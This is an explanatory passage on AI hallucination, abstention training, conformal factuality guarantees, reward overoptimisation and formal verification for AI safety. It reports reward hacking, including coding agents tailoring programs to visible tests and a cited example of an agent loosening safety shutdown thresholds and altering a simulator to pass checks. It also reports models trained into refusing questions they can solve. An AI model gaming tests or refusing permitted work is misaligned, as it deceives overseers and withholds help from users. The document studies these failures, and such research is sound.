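Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. The group argues that existing special tests for false statements will have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing. It proposes adding the threshold and the penalty to the instructions of existing tests. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold,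 but its formula gives 3.) A single model can then adapt and do well at every setting, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model wins at some settings and a bold one at others.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this scheme. It penalizes a date that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by a century. It doesn't allow for hedged answers or clarifying questions, and it is poorly suited to scoring a biography with one error among thirty claims. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does in a given use, so any standard set of penalties is partly arbitrary. Their argument is also based on how an ideal test-taker would behave, not on an experiment in which the new scoring reduced errors. Other researchers have used this scoring to train models, with mixed results.

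### Sources of confidence

To apply the threshold, a system needs an estimate of q. The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, averages them. The average can be high even when the one token that matters has a low probability. If a model writes a birthday in ten tokens, nine of them with probability 0.98 and the day with probability 0.10, the average is still 0.89. A token's probability may also be low because the model could word the same fact in two ways.

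Another way to estimate an answer's reliability is to generate several answers to the same question and count how many match in meaning. This would have revealed that DeepSeek-V3 was unreliable when it gave three different dates for one birthday. The method requires several generations per question, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence, but models tend to overstate it, and the numbers can be coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to report its confidence used only multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed finer values.

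Developers with access to the model's internal activations can train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether a statement is true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which a probe clearly outperformed methods based on output probabilities. Its developers had to train it on sentences that people had labelled true or false.

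Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful, because a model that is right 5% of the time and always reports 5% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are right.

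In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A weak model can achieve this largely by stating low confidence on every question.

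A second, more informative measure compares a model's ratio of right to wrong answers when it may abstain with its ratio when it must answer everything. The scale is logarithmic, and zero means no improvement. On difficult mathematics problems, the small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. The small model had trained on this kind of problem, and the commercial models date from 2025, so the result is better evidence that training can improve confidence estimates than of how well calibrated today's leading models are.

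### Training models to abstain

Wu and colleagues first put the wording proposed by Kalai and colleagues into the prompt, varied the threshold at random and rewarded the model based on that threshold. This failed because the model refused about equally often at every threshold, and refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

Training the model to state a confidence p with every answer worked better. One version of the reward was 2pv − p², where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. Ordinary software then compares the stated confidence with the user's threshold.

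He and colleagues traced the failure of the direct approach to GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group. If half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half are abstentions, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model got almost no signal about the threshold. The researchers removed the division, but this let the large penalties at high thresholds dominate training. They therefore also gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds, which does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

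The four-billion-parameter version of the model then abstained on about 19% of questions when the target accuracy was 10%, and on about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

On a verified version of SimpleQA, even the 30-billion-parameter model got only 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of ten accuracy targets, from 0% to 90%, by an average of 37 points. A model whose accuracy stayed at 8.3% throughout would have had almost exactly the same shortfall. The trained model abstained more than a model without this training, which reduced the number of wrong answers, but it barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

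*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, in which the model learns to refuse every question. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer, even when it can solve the question. As answers become rarer, the model gets fewer chances to learn that some earn points. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should pull it back, but that pull weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training record looks like steady improvement. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in one experiment had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

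GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation adds another distortion once answers are rare. In a group with one answer and many abstentions, the answer's advantage has the same size whatever penalty the developer set for wrong answers. The effective penalty is then 1, and the confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model always answer and report its confidence, as Wu and colleagues did, and applying the abstention threshold only when the system is in use. Their proof of collapse covers simplified models, not ordinary language models, where the same parameters control both whether to answer and what to write. The models that He and colleagues trained did not collapse, so direct abstention can work. Reported confidence still seems the safer choice, since a developer can check it against labelled answers and move the threshold without retraining.

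Agents that search the web have a particularly strong incentive to refuse, because refusing takes one step while a search takes many. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes rewarding refusal more on questions the model rarely gets right, with an adjustable exponent that shrinks this reward to discourage "lazy refusal".

### Conformal factuality

None of these training methods guarantees an error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, obtain a guarantee by adjusting the system's output with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works with any model and any confidence score. With 99 labelled examples and a target of at most 10% faulty answers, it works as follows:

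1. The model answers 99 sample questions, and a language model splits each answer into single claims.
2. The software scores every claim. In one version, the score is the number of times the claim appears in five further answers to the same question.
3. People label each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, the software records the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones. If the answer has no false claims, the record is lower than any possible score.
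5. The software sorts the 99 records from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
6. When a new question arrives, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

For the earlier sentence about Einstein, all five further answers might include his birth in Ulm and his Nobel Prize, while only two include the claim that he won it for the theory of relativity. The record for this answer would then be 2. If the cut-off is 3, the system keeps the first two claims and deletes the third.

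For n examples and an error target α, the cut-off is the record with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new question comes from the same source as the examples, its record is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is therefore no higher than the cut-off with probability 90/100, and in that case the software deletes every false claim.

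The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the released answer contains no false claim. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 91%. The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are true. It does not require calibrated confidence and would hold even with random scores, but the software would then have to delete many more true claims. The rank also limits how low the target can be. A 10% target needs at least 9 labelled examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

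Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims, and the method raised this share to about 80% by deleting about half of the claims. About three quarters of the answers were already free of errors on the other two collections, which were questions people had typed into Google and mathematics problems. The method raised this share by about 15 percentage points on both, deleting about a quarter of the claims for the Google questions and about a tenth for the mathematics problems.

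In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It got one power wrong, which made the total wrong too. The software deleted the faulty step and the total but kept the other two steps, which left the user with a correct partial solution.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 90% target is an average over questions. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, a system could meet it by giving error-free answers to 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones. The same averaging occurs in the abstention experiments. The larger model trained by He and colleagues missed its accuracy targets by an average of 0.1 points when results from all eight test sets were pooled, but by 37 points on the factual questions.

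A designer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate separately for each one, but needs labelled examples from each. Mohri and Hashimoto point to newer conformal methods for groups and for shifting data that could be combined with theirs.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples, while a real system reuses one set. With 99 examples and no ties, the true rate varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. In the experiments, which calibrated on 25 examples at a time, the measured rate varied by about 9 points.

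The guarantee no longer applies if the kind of question changes. A cut-off calibrated on questions about famous people may be far too low for obscure people, because the model makes more false claims about them and may repeat those claims more consistently. The guarantee also stops applying when the model changes, so each new version needs to be calibrated again.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method counts an answer as error-free even if every claim has been removed. When GPT-4 wrote a detailed biography of an athlete named Luis Guillermo Rivera, the method deleted all of it, and the user received a suggestion to try a search engine. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee that allows a fixed share of the remaining claims to be false, but it kept few additional claims.

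Deleting claims can also damage the rest of the answer, because the steps of an argument depend on one another. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the whole answer and highlight the low-confidence claims. This preserves the reasoning, but readers must decide what to do with a doubtful step, and the highlighting has no conformal guarantee.

### Impossibility results

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a good enough detector could remove this uncertainty altogether. Their detector is given a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it, but is not told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model can write a given statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, it is always correct about whether the model can write anything false.

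They prove that this is possible only if the true statements alone would eventually identify the real world. For most infinite collections of worlds, they would not. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model can write every statement. An adversary who chooses the order can hold back statement 1 until the detector reports a falsehood, which it must eventually do in case statement 1 really is false. The adversary then reveals statement 1, holds back the next one that has not appeared, and waits again. Every statement appears in the end, so all are true, yet the detector raises false alarms for ever. (The paper uses a different example, the multiples of an unknown number. That one is in fact solvable, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the set.)

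Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, because it then only has to check whether the model can produce any of them. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback. But the detector in their proof is a lookup table, which recognises a falsehood only after someone has labelled that exact statement. The proof doesn't establish how many labels a detector would need to classify new statements, or what happens when some labels are wrong.

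In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a related conflict between validity and breadth. A generator is valid if it eventually writes only true statements that it has not seen, and it has breadth if it can write all of them. In the numbered example, a generator can achieve validity alone by always writing a statement with a higher number than any it has seen, because those numbers will eventually all be higher than the false statement's. To have breadth as well, it would have to identify which statement is false, if any.

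One proof shows that a generator cannot both avoid false statements and cover all the true ones when true statements alone are not enough to identify the real world. The proof applies to all generators that write one token at a time, as language models do, and later work extended the result to other generators. For generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs, the conflict remains even if they may omit any finite number of true statements. Providing false statements labelled as false removes the conflict. A later algorithm gives up some breadth to avoid errors in the long run, while still covering a substantial part of the true statements.

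*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the forerunner of the birthday result, applies only to models whose probabilities match the patterns of their training text, so it is not a third barrier. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never makes a false statement. The theorem does not apply to this program because it does not imitate ordinary text.

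These theorems require a detector to behave perfectly, even in the worst case, after some unknown and possibly enormous number of examples. Practical systems rarely need to meet that standard. Real detectors can consult documents, run code and learn from labelled mistakes, and they are useful even if they catch only most errors. The theorems don't estimate how many errors such a detector would miss. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could at least detect when the share of false statements exceeds a chosen limit, which would be closer to the guarantees that conformal methods provide.

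## Choosing between a computable proxy and accepted uncertainty

Without a sound checker, a designer can optimise a *proxy*, a computable measure that stands in for quality, such as a reward model's score. Alternatively, the designer can accept that some answers will be wrong and withhold the doubtful ones or pay people to review them. Proxies work best when the software chooses among a few outputs, and they become less reliable as it searches harder for high scores. The right choice therefore depends on how hard the software optimises and how serious an error would be. Some researchers hope to reduce the remaining risk by proving that a system is safe, but critics doubt that anyone can specify safety or model the world well enough.

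### Why selection breaks a correlation

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a reward model scores a language model's answers from 0 to 10. Of every 100 answers, 89 are ordinary, with a quality and score of 5. Ten are good, with a quality and score of 8. The last is nonsense with a quality of 0, but it triggers a flaw in the reward model and scores 10. Score and quality correlate at 0.53 across all the answers, so the score looks like a useful guide. The table shows the result of best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers.

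| Answers sampled (N) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| 14 | 7.68 | 6.36 |
| 100 | 9.27 | 2.93 |
| 300 | 9.90 | 0.39 |

Extra sampling mostly produces good answers up to 14 samples, but after that it mostly produces answers that score well because of the flaw in the proxy. The score then keeps rising while quality collapses.

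*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, as classified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The table is a case of *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs so unusual that the normal relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds.

*Regressional* Goodhart is milder. If a proxy equals quality plus random noise, the highest scores are partly luck. When quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

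In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the model manipulates the proxy, as coding agents do when they tailor programs to visible tests.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as optimisation increases. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on the large model's choices between paired answers. They then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the large model's score, called the *gold* score.

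They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score follows

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 samples, and the gain disappears at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The group chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

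For reinforcement learning, the best fit for the gold score was R = d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Both the rise and the later fall in this score took more divergence than with best-of-N. A penalty for drifting from the original model acted like early stopping, changing where training ended but not the gold score at a given divergence. The group warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

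Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since bell-shaped noise alone would never make the gold score fall. They considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and advised caution in applying the curves to stronger ones. The experiments could not measure any gap between the gold model's choices and what people want.

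Later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached its best true score, 31.2%, at around step 240. The true score then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

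Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A designer should therefore let the limit K grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, because a lower limit wastes information in the data and a higher one risks overoptimisation. The returns from more data diminish sharply. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

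The proof assumes that quality follows a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, it fitted no better than growth proportional to log M, so the experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

### Errors with heavy tails

How badly a proxy fails also depends on how often it makes extreme errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a proxy score as quality plus error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimising the proxy still improves quality, though less than the score suggests. If the errors have a heavier tail than quality does, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs.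 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case "strong" and the case where quality has the heavier tail "benign".

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty on drift from the original model cannot rule out failure when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance that an output's score exceeds t is 1/t², so one output in 10^12 scores above a million purely through error. A model could produce such outputs once in 100,000 tries and behave normally otherwise. Its average score would rise by at least 10 without its answers getting any better. Its divergence from the original would be about 0.00015, less than a thousandth of the divergence of best-of-two sampling.

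The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. The scores of two open models mostly looked bell-shaped. The group also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found that producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, relaxing the drift penalty can raise quality without limit. They consider independence unlikely, and the falling curves in the earlier experiments also suggest that real errors depend on quality. Capping the score prevents the extreme case in their proof but not every failure. In the table above, quality falls almost to zero even though the score never exceeds 10.

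### Stopping early and hedging

If quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-N and several related methods, average quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores.

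HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which favours high-scoring answers but does not always pick the top one. In one test, the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of its scores, yet the softer method still produced answers about 10% better than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. The method needs true scores from a source such as people or a stronger and more expensive judge, but only once, for calibration.

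*EvalStop* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, stopping a run based on separate evaluations instead of the training reward. In simulation, 98% of its stops were justified and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but it has not yet been tested on real training records.

Another approach lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the error from the answer's score. On school arithmetic, the accuracy of plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

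The penalty could not make up for a poor proxy. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer gave 22.1%.

Too much caution wastes samples when the proxy is reliable. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the level of caution for each question. If many answers score close to the maximum, the method gives less weight to small differences in score, because the top answer may rank first only through a scoring error. If only a few answers stand out, it favours them strongly. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, this generally reached higher accuracy than a fixed cautious rule and avoided the fall in accuracy that plain best-of-N shows as the number of samples grows. The method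 estimates the pattern from the highest scores, and the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

### A worked decision

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A test passes all the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 76 answers pass and 6 of those are wrong. The system also has a confidence score for each answer, and withholding the 30 passing answers with the lowest scores removes 25 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Each right answer released adds 1 point, and the table shows the total when each wrong one subtracts 1 point and when it subtracts 15.

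| Policy | Right released | Wrong released | Total if an error costs 1 | Total if an error costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 70 | 30 | 40 | −380 |
| Release all passes | 70 | 6 | 64 | −20 |
| Release only confident passes | 45 | 1 | 44 | 30 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is below 5 points, the test alone scores best, because adding a confidence threshold discards too many right answers. The two policies tie at a penalty of 5, where 70 − 6 × 5 and 45 − 5 both equal 40. Above that, adding the threshold scores higher. At a penalty of 15, using the test alone is worse than releasing nothing, even though 92% of the answers it passes are right. Above 45, even the answers that pass both the test and the threshold lose points overall, and the system should release nothing without a better check.

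Now suppose the developer trains the model against the test, and the model learns to get 60% of its wrong answers through. The 70 right answers still pass, but so do 18 wrong ones. Releasing every answer that passes scores 52 points if the penalty for an error is 1 point, and −200 if it is 15. If the confidence threshold still removes the same shares of right and wrong passes, it leaves 45 right and 3 wrong. With the 15-point penalty, the total is then 0, the same as releasing nothing. The total is even lower if training has also made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

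The developer could easily mistake this for progress, because the share of answers that pass has risen from 76% to 88%. Checking a random sample of 50 passing answers by hand would reveal the problem, since a reviewer should find about 4 errors before the training and about 10 afterwards. Even a designer who relies mainly on a proxy therefore needs some human review, repeated whenever the model or the amount of optimisation changes.

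People can also review the withheld answers. Before training against the test, a perfect reviewer would recover 25 right answers from the 30 withheld. At the higher error penalty, this is worthwhile if the deduction for each review is less than 25/30, or 0.83 points. Reviewing the 46 confident passes as well would prevent one error and save 15 points, so it is worthwhile only if the deduction is less than 15/46, or 0.33 points per review.

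When an error loses 1 point, the alternative to reviewing the 30 doubtful answers is to release them unchecked. Reviewing them then saves only 5 points, so each review is worth at most about 0.17 points. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they accept one of the 5 wrong answers when an error loses 15 points, the gain from reviewing the withheld answers drops from 25 points to 10, and each review is worth at most 0.33 points. In the study of research reports described earlier, specialists at first labelled only 61% of the hidden test claims correctly.

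A proxy alone is a reasonable choice when errors do little harm and it selects among only a few outputs, as when ranking five drafts that a person will read anyway. As errors become more serious, the designer should add a confidence threshold, ideally set with labelled examples, as in the conformal methods. When the proxy barely correlates with quality, as on the difficult reasoning tasks, optimising for it is worse than not using it. Human review is most useful for answers near the threshold, where it changes the most decisions, and for random audits.

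Abstaining to avoid false claims can limit what a system can do, even in theory. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim when it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It proves that, under these strict definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot always match human ability.

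### Proving safety against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components that are meant to give stronger assurance than a tested proxy can. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

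The rules of chess give a chess program a complete world model, but a model for software that runs a power grid would have to cover equipment, demand and weather. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, Andrew Dickson argues that the real world is too messy to model completely, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he adds, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

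Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that one proposed guarantee would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also expects that developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools could not compete.

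Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and setting in question, and that it can overestimate effects that are uncertain. This is a good answer for a machine whose limits engineers already know, but a weaker one for a living cell, where nobody knows which effects the model leaves out. Overestimating effects also means rejecting some safe outputs, just as the Linux verifier rejects some safe programs.

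Supporters also argue that AI will make formal proofs much easier to produce, and the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that they were right. But making proofs easier to produce does not make a world model more accurate or a specification more complete, and those were the critics' main concerns.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example of the specification problem. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A verifier that the agent cannot modify would prevent it from altering the simulator, but not from loosening the thresholds if the specification limited only the number of power cuts.

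Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. The designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can bring at least one of them about. For a coding agent, they suggest, that could be millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, except possibly those in the same known group. People's preferences are probably more regular than that, so the estimate may be far too high.

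*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy with even a slight specification error can be catastrophic. However, the proof uses an artificial proxy that is wrong only near the worst possible outcome, and according to the paper, the most natural proxies are likely to be well aligned. Marklund and colleagues prove that even limited information about people's preferences can be useful if the agent's optimisation is also limited. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and it matches the peak in the overoptimisation curve.

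The best-known programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. Because general AI models had improved faster than expected, it would focus on making the tools broader and more powerful.

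ARIA has cancelled the part of its *Safeguarded AI* programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to the programme's funding page. The main page now gives the programme's focus as mathematical assurance tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to progress in AI, not to the critics. The new focus nevertheless makes the world model easier to write, because the rules of a programming language describe most of what a program can do, while no comparable rules exist for a power grid or a cell.
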